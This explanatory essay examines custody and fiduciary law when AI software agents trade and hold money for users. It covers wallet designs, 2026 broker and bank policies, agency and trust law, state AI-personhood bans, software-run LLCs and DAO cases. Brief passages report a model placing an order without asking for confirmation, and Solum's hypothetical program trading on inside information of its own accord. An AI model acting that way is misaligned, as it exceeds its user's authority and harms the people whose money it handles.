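# Legal custody and fiduciary duty when software agents hold assets for people

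## How software comes to hold money for people, and the legal ideas involved

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person rather than only answering questions. Today it is usually built on a large language model. In 2026, brokers, card networks and digital-asset exchanges opened their services to such programs, which now trade, pay and hold money for ordinary customers. Two older bodies of law are relevant. Custody rules determine who counts as holding another person's assets and how that holder must protect them. Fiduciary law requires someone with power over another person's affairs to use it in that person's interest. Judges and legislators developed these bodies of law for people and companies. Most legal systems treat software as neither, so a program cannot own the money it moves or owe anyone a legal duty.

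Suppose a user gives a software agent control of 10,000 dollars and tells it to invest the money, buying market data as needed. The program has a provider, the company that offers it to users and runs it, and a developer, the company that trained the underlying model or wrote the code. One company may be both. A bank, broker or exchange may also be involved. What the user can lose, and who the user can complain to, depends heavily on how the program gets control of the money.

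### Keys, wallets and smart contracts

Money in a bank or brokerage account is an entry in that firm's records. The firm changes the entry when it accepts that an instruction came from the customer, and it can refuse, delay or sometimes reverse a payment. A digital asset such as bitcoin is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together with no single firm in charge. The entry is recorded at an address, which has a private key, a very long secret number. To move the asset, someone uses the key to digitally sign a transfer order. The computers on the network check the signature against the matching public key and record the transfer if the signature is valid.

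Blockchains do not check who signed a transaction or why. Anyone who can use an asset's key can move the asset, so a thief's signature works as well as the owner's. The owner usually has nobody to ask for a refund. The US exchange Coinbase warns customers that payments their software agents settle on a blockchain are irreversible.

A wallet is the software or device that stores private keys and signs with them. In a hosted wallet, a company keeps the key and signs when the customer asks, so the customer's position resembles a bank account holder's. In a self-held wallet, the user keeps the key, and no company can freeze the money or restore it if the key is lost. Some wallets split the key into shares so that no single share can produce a signature.

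A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain and run by its network, that holds and moves digital assets by set rules, such as "pay 100 dollars a week to this address". Its author may keep a key that can change the rules or empty the contract, or may give up that power permanently.

### Four ways to put 10,000 dollars under a software agent

With a **linked account**, the money stays in the user's own bank or brokerage account, and the software agent gets access to it. Some users hand over their username and password. The login then looks to the bank like the customer's own, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that many banks cannot tell whether the user directed what the program does next. The alternative is a connection that the bank or brokerage offers, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside services.

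The broker Robinhood launched such a connection in May 2026. As Robinhood (2026) described it, the user opens a separate trading account, deposits the 10,000 dollars there and connects a software agent of their choice. The agent sends an order, Robinhood executes it and notifies the user, and the user can disconnect the agent at any time. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account but can see balances, account numbers and order histories across all of the user's accounts.

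Coinbase also lets the user cap the size of a single order and the total over any 24 hours, and its servers refuse any order that would exceed either cap. The software agent cannot withdraw money from the account, except for payments of up to 5 dollars each to listed data sellers. Nothing in the program's instructions can alter these limits, but the caps are optional and do not cover every kind of transaction. A daily cap of 1,000 dollars also only slows a malfunctioning program, which could still put the whole sum into a worthless token in under ten days. Coinbase points out that a data budget typed into the chat is only an instruction to the program, and the company's servers do not enforce it.

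With a **hosted wallet**, the provider or a wallet company working with it holds the 10,000 dollars or the key that controls them. The software agent asks for a transfer, and the company's system checks the request against its rules and signs with the key if the request passes. The user depends on the company to sign the transfers it should and refuse the rest.

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, a product separate from its linked accounts, work roughly this way. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) explained in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, out of the language model's reach, and that the wallets have caps per session and per transaction. But they called the wallets "non-custodial". Coinbase's documentation calls the product a self-custody wallet controlled by the software agent, while the documentation for Base, the blockchain that Coinbase launched,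 calls it a "managed wallet". These labels suggest that the holder is the user, the program and the company, respectively. Legal custody depends on what each party can actually do with the key and on the wording of the statute, not on the label.

With a capped permission, the user keeps the main key and grants the software agent a limited right to sign, which the user can revoke. Suppose the wallet holds 10,000 dollars and the user lets the agent spend 200 dollars a day, payable only to addresses on a list. The agent signs a payment, the wallet's rules check the amount and the recipient, and the payment goes through or fails. The user can still move all 10,000 dollars. If the agent goes wrong and the user revokes the permission after three days, the loss should be around 600 dollars.

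The nearest commercial product comes from Circle, the company behind USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Circle writes that users keep custody, and that the software agent never sees the key shares and works within spending limits. Users can also list permitted recipients and block particular smart contracts. TON Docs' *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a more literal version on the TON blockchain, where the wallet is itself a smart contract that records the user as owner and the software agent as operator, each with a separate key. The wallet is a developer preview without a security audit, and its makers recommend trying it only on a test network. The lack of an audit matters more here than it would for a bank's software, because this design relies on the contract's code to separate the owner's powers from the operator's.

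The money can also be held so that no person or company controls it. The user can send the 10,000 dollars, as digital tokens, to a smart contract whose author gave up the power to change it. Or a program can generate a private key and keep it inside a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer chip that is closed off from the rest of the machine. The chip issues a signed statement of which code is running inside, so that outsiders can check it. In either case, the money moves only when the code permits. The user can get it back only if the code includes a way to withdraw it, and an error in the code may be permanent.

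Companies already use the hardware without going this far. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a seller of blockchain services, writes that Coinbase's wallets keep their keys in such enclaves and that even Coinbase's operators cannot read them, but this is a vendor's description, not an audit. Even if it is right, a company that cannot read a key may still control the service that passes on requests to use it, and Coinbase screens transfers and blocks those it considers high-risk. Its product therefore still belongs with hosted wallets, although a dishonest employee would find it much harder to steal from than an ordinary hosted wallet.

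### Agency, trust, custody and fiduciary duty

Engineers use the word "agent" for a program that acts. In law, an agent is a person or company that has agreed to act on another's behalf and under that other's control. The two senses are easy to confuse, and confusing them suggests that the program itself owes the user something. Stern and Greenwood write in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the software is not a legal entity and cannot be liable, but that the provider that runs it may be the user's legal agent.

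**Agency** is the relationship between a legal agent and the person it acts for, the principal. For example, an estate agent negotiates the price of a house and handles the paperwork for a buyer. The agreement need not be explicit. In Stern and Greenwood's example, a bar manager who runs the menu has implied authority to order supplies in the bar's name. In either case, the principal becomes a party to the contract.

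A **trust** is an arrangement in which one person holds title to property that must be used for another's benefit. For example, a grandmother might transfer $10,000 to an uncle to pay for a child's schooling. The uncle becomes the legal owner, and the bank takes orders from him alone. If he spends the money on a car, a court can make him repay the trust.

**Custody** means holding another's assets or having the power to take possession of them, though the exact definition varies by statute. For example, a bank has custody of a pension fund's share certificates when it keeps them in its vault. The bank releases them when the fund's managers tell it to and has no say in what the fund buys or sells.

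**Fiduciary duty** is the legal duty of someone who holds power over another person's affairs. For example, a lawyer settling an injured client's claim owes the client a duty of loyalty, which forbids taking a payment from the insurer for accepting a low settlement, and a duty of care, which requires preparing the case with the skill and diligence of a prudent lawyer. *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports' innovation lab to build software agents that serve consumers, defines care more loosely, as reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. That is close to the duty everyone owes others under ordinary negligence law, whereas a fiduciary owes care to a particular person because of the fiduciary's role.

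These ideas overlap but are not the same. The estate agent never owns the house, while the uncle owns the money and takes no orders from the child. The bank with the vault has possession but no discretion, so it may owe little beyond safekeeping and obedience. "Fiduciary" describes the duties that come with a position, and a legal agent, a trustee or a custodian can be a fiduciary. The estate agent and the uncle both are, but whether the bank is depends on what else it has agreed to do.

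A human wealth manager often combines several of these roles, but software tends to separate them. When the user links a brokerage account, the broker holds the 10,000 dollars, and the provider, which holds none of it, runs the program that chooses the trades. Each company can then argue that it is not responsible for the function the other performs.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money or key | Who can move the 10,000 dollars | Nearest human role |
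|---|---|---|---|
| Linked account | Bank, broker or exchange | The user; the software agent, within its permissions | The firm resembles a custodian; the provider may be a legal agent |
| Hosted wallet | Provider or wallet company | The company's system, at the software agent's request | A custodian, and perhaps a legal agent as well |
| Capped permission | User | The user, without limit; the software agent, up to the cap | The provider resembles an employer whose staff carry the user's company card |
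| Sealed key or unattended contract | No person or company | The software agent or contract, as the code permits | None that fits well |

Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, has taken the comparison with trustees furthest. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Ma considers OpenClaw, a popular open-source software agent that starts itself on a timer and works while its user sleeps. It pursues a goal the user has delegated, by methods it selects, with consequences that fall on the user, which Ma considers the essential elements of agency. Its standing authority and discretion make it look to Ma like a trustee. But Ma also concedes that the program holds no title, that no one can sue it, and that its "fiduciary duty" is a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own. The lack of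 title seems to defeat the comparison, since title is what makes someone a trustee. The comparison is still sound as a point about power, because a program that acts continuously and without asking has the kind of control over a person's affairs that led courts to impose fiduciary duties on people.

### What companies offered in 2026

Payment companies have mostly chosen to give software agents narrow, disposable means of payment. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced a wallet that gives an agent a single-use card number or a similar payment token without revealing the user's real card details. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* describes a procedure for developers in which the customer approves the specific purchase before the agent receives anything it can spend. In June, Visa and OpenAI agreed to bring Visa payments into OpenAI's products, with Visa supplying the network and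 security (Visa, 2026). Users will set permissions for these payments, such as spending caps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* (2026). For businesses, Ant International introduced an account that software agents can use to move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

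Brokers and exchanges have gone further. In August Scalable Capital began letting customers place real trades from inside ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, which no European bank had offered before, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). Robinhood's launch included a virtual credit card with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase. By late October Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertised software agents inside its own app, with approval of each trade on by default. Coinbase compared its linked accounts to handing over a gift card rather than a bank account. It also offers Coinbase Advisor, an automated service in its app that a registered investment adviser runs, so a Coinbase customer can get automated help with the same money on two different legal footings.

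An approval step protects users less if it depends on the model. When Coinbase tested placing orders through its connection to AI models, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, but ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product.

Large US banks have moved the other way. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Charles Schwab blocks outside software agents that try to log in as clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that a particular agent might try 30 to 50 times a week. He takes these numbers, which are small for a firm of Schwab's size, as a sign that few clients want to use such agents. Schwab lets some clients trade through language models over connections it controls, but does not let the models move money out. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America also have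 restrictions. Mills found most banks willing to grant programs read-only access to accounts, or moving towards granting it.

The banks say they restrict software agents for safety, but they also have a commercial reason. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America also said it will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for a payment that AI authorises.

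Firms that allow software agents use their terms to assign responsibility for what the agents do. Coinbase makes the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising the agent's actions. Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions and says it does not supervise or monitor outside agents, although it promises in the same announcement that its support staff can look up what a user asked the agent to do and what it then did. Courts and regulators would have to decide whether such terms are enforceable. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an argument by the firm Gamma Law that, because courts cannot award damages against software, responsibility for each transaction has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legal person. That leaves open what the other parties owe the user.

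## Whether software can own property, be a trustee or act as a legal agent

Under present US law, software cannot own property, hold it in trust or act as a legal agent, because all three involve rights and duties that only a legal person can have. A legal person is a human being or any other entity, such as a company, to which the law gives rights or duties of its own. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) gives some stranger examples. Temples had legal rights in Rome, admiralty courts can find a ship "guilty", and in a 1925 case from India an appeal court appointed a lawyer for a family idol in a dispute over who should keep it. A legislature could therefore make software a legal person, but the US states that have passed laws on the question so far have moved to rule it out.

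### The rule in agency and trust law

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard summary of US agency law. It is not a statute, but judges often follow it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Section 1.04 limits "person" to individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under a comment to that section, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is at present an instrumentality of whoever uses it.

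In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, treated such a program like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" unconnected with the job. According to DeMott, the user of a malfunctioning program cannot avoid liability this way, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated the malfunction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, also treats the program as a tool. It uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes a machine that is the tool of the person using it.

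The rule also has a practical reason, because a program has no money to pay what an agent might owe its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend up to 100 dollars on a delivery but spends 150. If the overspend was unauthorised, the agent owes the principal 50 dollars.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the program cannot even be a subagent, a helper whom the provider appoints and who also owes duties to the user. Its first reason is that a subagent must be personally liable to the user, which a program cannot be. Its second is that a subagent must put the user's interests ahead of the provider's, whereas the provider's standing instructions override the user's. The second reason seems weaker, because a human broker also refuses some client orders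 under the firm's rules and is still a legal agent. But the first is enough to support the paper's conclusion that only the provider could be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what the program does.

Trust law has a similar limit. As Solum reported, the Second Restatement of Trusts allows individuals, governments and corporations to be trustees. Even children and people it calls insane qualify, although a Virginia court removed a child trustee in 1916. But a trustee must hold title, which a program cannot do. If a user's will named a software agent as trustee, a court would usually appoint a person or a company instead, because courts do not normally let a trust fail for lack of a trustee.

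A human trustee can still use the program. Trustees have a duty not to let someone else run the trust for them, but Solum thought this duty would probably not prevent such use. The settlor, the person who sets up the trust, can permit the delegation. Also, a trustee who relies on a program is using an instrument, not delegating to another person.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho passed the first of these laws that year. Its sponsor was more worried about orangutans with rights and trees that own themselves than about AI, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), and the statute covers animals, the environment and inanimate objects as well as AI. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity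 to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) classifies the law as applying mainly to government, not private companies. A Utah company could presumably still call its program a "trustee" in its marketing, but no Utah court could treat the program as one. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

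North Dakota's 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI and to corporations, but Liebman found that legislators removed the prohibition before passing it. The enacted version contains a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes, so it is somewhat misleading that lists of these bans usually include North Dakota. In Tennessee, by contrast, a law of April 2026 defines "person" in the Tennessee Code to exclude AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine (FastDemocracy's *HB 849* tracks the measure).

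Ohio's bill deals with property most directly, but it has not passed. *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, would bar AI from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also void any attempt to hold AI liable. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts should be able to say that a human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and none after that. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline.

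The Ohio bill would attribute all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. This is a drafting problem because the clause, read literally, could attribute a user's $10,000 in a hosted wallet to the provider. The bill has no exception for client money, though a court would probably not take away the user's property because of such a general clause. Under a better provision of the bill, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability for the harm it causes.

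Other states have considered similar measures. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026. It seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations. In September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

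The enacted laws change little for users today, because programs had no legal rights before them either. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in the future. The article opposes the bans, arguing that a program with its own goals and assets might respond to fines as companies do, and that without AI personhood, there might be no human or company clearly at fault when a very autonomous program causes harm. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) also reports on legal scholars who think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI itself as well as the company. The danger, which Claggett describes, is that companies would push liability onto software. Someone who has lost money could recover only as much as the program holds, and a provider that could choose the defendant would have a strong incentive to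 choose a program with few assets.

### Solum's artificial trustee

Solum's 1992 essay is still the most careful argument about whether the law should ever let a program be a trustee. He imagines programs gradually replacing human trustees. At first, a human trustee uses a program to invest in listed securities, pay the beneficiaries and file tax returns, but makes the final decisions. Then programs become better investors than people, and settlors start to require trustees to follow the program's advice. One trustee can then look after thousands of trusts and does little except sign documents. Eventually a settlor removes the human, perhaps to save the trustee's fee or to avoid the risk of embezzlement.

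Corporations can be trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum does not regard this as decisive, because a corporation has human directors, but it shifts the question to whether the program is competent. He starts with an easy case, a trust that may invest only in publicly traded securities and has explicit rules for events such as a beneficiary's death. He assumes that a program could invest soundly, make the payments and notice the death, and then considers whether that would be enough for it to serve as trustee.

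One objection is that the program could not be held responsible for a breach. A trustee who invests carelessly has to make good the loss, and a program has no assets. Solum replied that it could carry insurance, possibly at a lower price than a human trustee would pay. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, though, and a court cannot jail a program. Solum replied that we punish trustees largely to deter theft, and that the program he had in mind was incapable of stealing. He was less sure about other reasons for punishment. It is hard to see how a program could deserve to suffer, or what other trustees would learn from seeing one switched off. But he noted that corporations raise much the same problem and are still subject to criminal law.

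The reply about theft now looks weak. Solum conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information obtained from other programs. A software agent that picks its own methods is much closer to that program than to the one in his main example. The reply about insurance is better, but it does little to support legal personhood, because a provider can already buy insurance that protects users against its program's mistakes without any change in the program's legal status.

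Another objection is that following rules, however elaborate, is not the same as exercising judgment. Solum used an example from the Restatement, in which a trust's terms require investment in Imperial Russian bonds and a revolutionary government then repudiates them. A sensible trustee would ask a court for permission to stop buying, whereas a program might keep buying and register only that the price had fallen. Solum offered three answers. The settlor could write broader terms, but no one can anticipate everything. The terms could bring in a human when the program cannot handle a situation, but the program would have to detect that it needs help. Finally, the program could be capable enough to handle new situations itself, which Solum did not expect soon.

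Solum applied the same objection to fairness and to litigation. Suppose one beneficiary gets the income for life and another gets the capital afterwards. If the first unexpectedly needs money, paying them more leaves less for the second, and the trustee has to be impartial between them. Solum thought settlors could avoid the problem by using a program only for trusts with a single beneficiary, or by forbidding any departure from the terms. Otherwise the program would need a sense of fairness. In a lawsuit, a trustee has to decide whether to settle and whether the lawyers are doing too much work at the trust's expense. Solum pointed out that human trustees often do this badly. The program could rely on its lawyers' advice, or hand over to a human until the case was finished.

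One objection to these solutions is that the human in reserve is the real trustee, since that person makes the decisions that require discretion. Solum argued that a program might run thousands of trusts without ever calling on the human, and that it would be odd to call someone who had no contact with a trust its trustee. He compared this to a friend who agrees to look after a simple trust on the understanding that a lawyer will take over if serious trouble arises. If none does, nobody would say that the unnamed lawyer had been the trustee all along.

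Solum concluded that a program would have to be fit to serve as a general trustee, because the law has no category of trustee for simple trusts only. He saw some advantages in creating such a category, including lower costs and less self-dealing. But he thought the law should not let a program be a trustee if it would abandon the trust whenever someone filed an unexpected lawsuit.

The objection that software lacks the judgment to be a trustee is much weaker than it was in 1992. A current language model can recognise that a government has repudiated its bonds and explain what a trustee should do about it, although it may not do so reliably enough to manage the money unsupervised. The objection that software cannot answer for a breach of trust is as strong as before, because making a model more capable does not give it money to compensate the beneficiaries.

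### Companies run by software

A company is a legal person that can own property, so a program that controlled a company could effectively own property too. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, described a way to arrange this in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). It relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a US form of company whose members can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program determines, and then withdraws. If the founder put in 10,000 dollars, that money now belongs to a company that has no members and is controlled by software.

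Many LLC statutes present an obstacle to this plan because they dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that under the uniform act on which many states have based their statutes, this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. In a variant of the plan, two companies own each other, so neither is ever without a member. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejected the idea that LLC law gives software this route to personhood. The statutory text poses a problem for Bayern's argument, since an operating agreement is an agreement of the members, and it is unclear why it should bind anyone once there are none. A judge might also doubt that legislators meant to permit ownerless companies merely because they did not list the 90-day rule among those that members cannot change. The rules also differ between states, so the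 plan might work in one and fail in another.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) takes the possibility seriously and warns that it would suit criminals and terrorists, because a company with no human behind it has nobody to imprison or shame. LoPucki also doubts that legislators would stop it, because states and countries compete for incorporation business and a company formed in a permissive place can generally operate elsewhere. The warning does not depend entirely on Bayern's reading of the statutes, since a company whose nominal human owner never interferes would be nearly as hard to hold to account.

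The personhood statutes do not clearly rule out this arrangement. AI Frontiers notes that they do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation, and Liebman cites an argument by the legal scholar Linda Halsey that Idaho's ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies that AI operates. Ohio's bill would void the appointment of AI as a manager or in any "similar role", though Bayern's design does not formally appoint the program to anything. The bill would also let claimants hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers a more direct approach, in which legislators would allow AI to serve as a director, officer or manager in its own right. Rhee thinks this would be desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool.

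A user would be somewhat better off with a software-run company than with a program alone. The company can hold title, and a court can order it to pay or put a receiver in charge of it. But a claim against an LLC normally reaches only the company's own assets. If the program has lost all of the 10,000 dollars and the company owns nothing else, the user can win a judgment but would normally recover nothing.

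### Code that nobody operates

Some users keep tokens in smart contracts that no company runs and nobody can alter. Courts have had to decide whether anyone owns such code and who is legally responsible for it.

The leading case on ownership is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit decided in November 2024. It concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pool deposits so that outsiders cannot match them with withdrawals. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued. The sanctions statute let the government block "property" in which a foreign national has an interest, and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them. More than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed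 anyone's power to update the code, and after that no one could switch the contracts off or keep anyone from using them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that they counted as contracts or services under its regulations.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month the trial court set aside the designation and barred the government from enforcing it. The appeals court was interpreting one sanctions statute, and its reasoning covers only code that nobody can change, not the tokens held in it. A user who deposits tokens in such a contract may well still own them, but no one else can return them, so a court has nobody it can order to do so.

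In most projects, though, someone can still change the code. Often it is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run a set of smart contracts. DAOs have tended to present themselves as software with no legal existence that a court could recognise, but judges in California have not been persuaded.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US derivatives regulator sued a DAO over unlawful leveraged trading. The founders had moved the business from a company to the DAO in 2021, partly, the regulator alleged, to put it beyond the reach of enforcement. In December 2022 the judge held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, and that the regulator had properly served it with papers through its website's help chat and online forum. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment ordering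 it to pay about 644,000 dollars and shut down its website. The case establishes that a DAO can be a defendant, but it is weak authority on anything else because nobody defended the DAO on the merits.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which involved an earlier form of the same project, is closer to the situation of a user whose assets are in the code. In November 2021 a thief used a phishing email to get private keys from one of the developers and took about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego held that they had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership and that the holders of its voting tokens were the partners. Each partner in a general partnership can be personally liable for all of its debts.

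In a later case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the judge was more selective about who counts as a partner. The plaintiff had lost money on the DAO's tokens and claimed that they were unregistered securities. In November 2024 the judge, in San Francisco, accepted that Lido DAO could be a general partnership. He let the claim proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly helped run it. He dismissed a fourth investor because the complaint did not show that it had done the same. Both this ruling and *Sarcuni* decided motions to dismiss, for which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so neither establishes that any token holder must pay. A DAO can also limit its members' liability by registering as a company. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to form LLCs since 2021, and members of an LLC can generally lose only what they put in.

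Developers have had more success in court, at least when someone else misused their code. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, buyers of scam tokens who could not identify the scammers sued the company behind Uniswap, a set of smart contracts on which anyone can offer a token for sale. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in August 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone had used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims and sent the state-law claims back to the trial court. Uniswap's contracts had worked as intended, and the fraud lay in the tokens that strangers sold through them. A car maker can still be liable if the brakes fail, and similarly *Risley* does not protect a developer whose own code loses the money.

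### Whom the user can sue

If the user's 10,000 dollars disappear from a smart contract, the user cannot sue the program or the contract. The realistic defendants depend on how the loss happened.

If a thief took the money, the user has a claim against the thief, which is often worthless because nobody can find the thief. If the thief got in because someone had been careless with a key, *Sarcuni* supports a negligence claim against those who ran the project, and possibly against holders of its voting tokens. If the code contained an error, the user can try to sue whoever wrote or supplied it for negligence, for a defective product, or for false statements about its safety. These claims are uncertain because US courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and the terms of service may exclude liability. A claim that developers owe users fiduciary duties is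 even harder to win, though an English appeal court thought it arguable in *Tulip Trading*. If the code worked as written and the software agent made a bad choice, the smart contract's developers are unlikely to be liable, and the user's best claim is against the provider that supplied the software agent.

The remedy also depends on who still has power over the code. If someone holds a key that can change it, a court can order that person to return the tokens; otherwise, it can at most award damages from someone's other assets. A key sealed inside a computer chip is an intermediate case. A court can give orders to the machine's owner, who can switch it off, but doing so might make the money permanently inaccessible.

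The partnership cases also create a risk for users. A software agent that trades freely might buy a DAO's voting tokens because they look cheap. Under the broad approach in *Sarcuni*, holding those tokens could be enough to make the user a partner and expose the user to claims from other people who lost money. Under the narrower approach in *Samuels*, a user who never votes is probably safe, but a software agent that votes on the user's behalf could change that. A user who counts as a partner could lose more than the 10,000 dollars.

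## When a software agent's transaction binds the user

A contract that a software agent makes usually binds its user, even if the user never saw the terms and the program did not follow its instructions. Agency law alone does not easily produce this result, because it binds people to what others do with authority, and a program cannot be a legal agent. Around 2000, US lawmakers avoided this problem by passing statutes under which a contract made by a program needs no legal agent. The statutes cover programs' mistakes in much less detail, so judges have had to adapt the older law of mistake.

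### Authority when the agent is human

A human broker who is asked to buy shares for a user has **actual authority** to do what the broker reasonably believes the user wants, based on the user's words and conduct. The broker has **apparent authority** if something the user did leads the seller to reasonably believe that the broker may act for the user. The broker's own assurances to the seller are not enough. For example, the user might tell a seller that the broker handles all their purchases, and later privately tell the broker to stop. If the broker buys from that seller the next day, the purchase binds the user, because the seller had no way of knowing about the change.

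If the broker had neither kind of authority, the user can refuse the deal or ratify it, which means accepting it afterwards. Keeping the shares after learning of the purchase may count as ratification. The user cannot ratify only the profitable part of a single transaction. If the user refuses, the seller can normally claim against the broker, who implicitly promised to have authority.

A court could apply these rules to software in two ways. It could treat the provider as the legal agent and the program as the provider's means of acting. Or it could follow DeMott and treat the program as the user's tool, in which case the program's orders are the user's own and the court need not ask whether the program had authority. On the second approach, a spending limit set in the program but not disclosed to the seller gives the user no defence against the seller.

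### Statutes that need no legal agent

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes the second approach. An "electronic agent" under the Act includes a computer program used to start or respond to transactions "without review or action by an individual". Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract, and Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, specifies that they can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers contracts between a program and a person, such as a shopper on a website. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official commentary, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent.

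The drafters assumed that programs could act only within their preset programming. But they noted in their commentary that AI might one day let programs learn and write new instructions for themselves, and they invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A software agent built on a language model therefore very probably meets the definition.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to look to other law, usually state law.

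Section 10 of the uniform act, which covers errors, gives little help to a user whose own software goes wrong. It lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 5,000 instead of 500 into a shop's order form, if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. A buyer can also undo a transaction if the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the buyer followed it, and the seller skipped a check that would have caught the error. Section 10 leaves other errors to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

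UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* deals with unpredictable software more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted the text in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) described it as a framework for automated international contracts, including those that use AI or smart contracts. It covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, so on a plain reading it includes language models. The model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

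Article 7 attributes a program's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the program for that purpose. The user cannot avoid attribution merely because the action was unexpected. But under Article 8, the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

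The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn more about how these programs fail. A user in 2026 can hardly claim that no one could have expected a language model to misread an instruction, though a particular error could still be bizarre enough to qualify.

In August 2025, the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the model law into EU rules or to rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms (Bertuzzi, 2025). *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) has since set out draft terms that businesses could use, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

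### The trades in *Quoine v B2C2*

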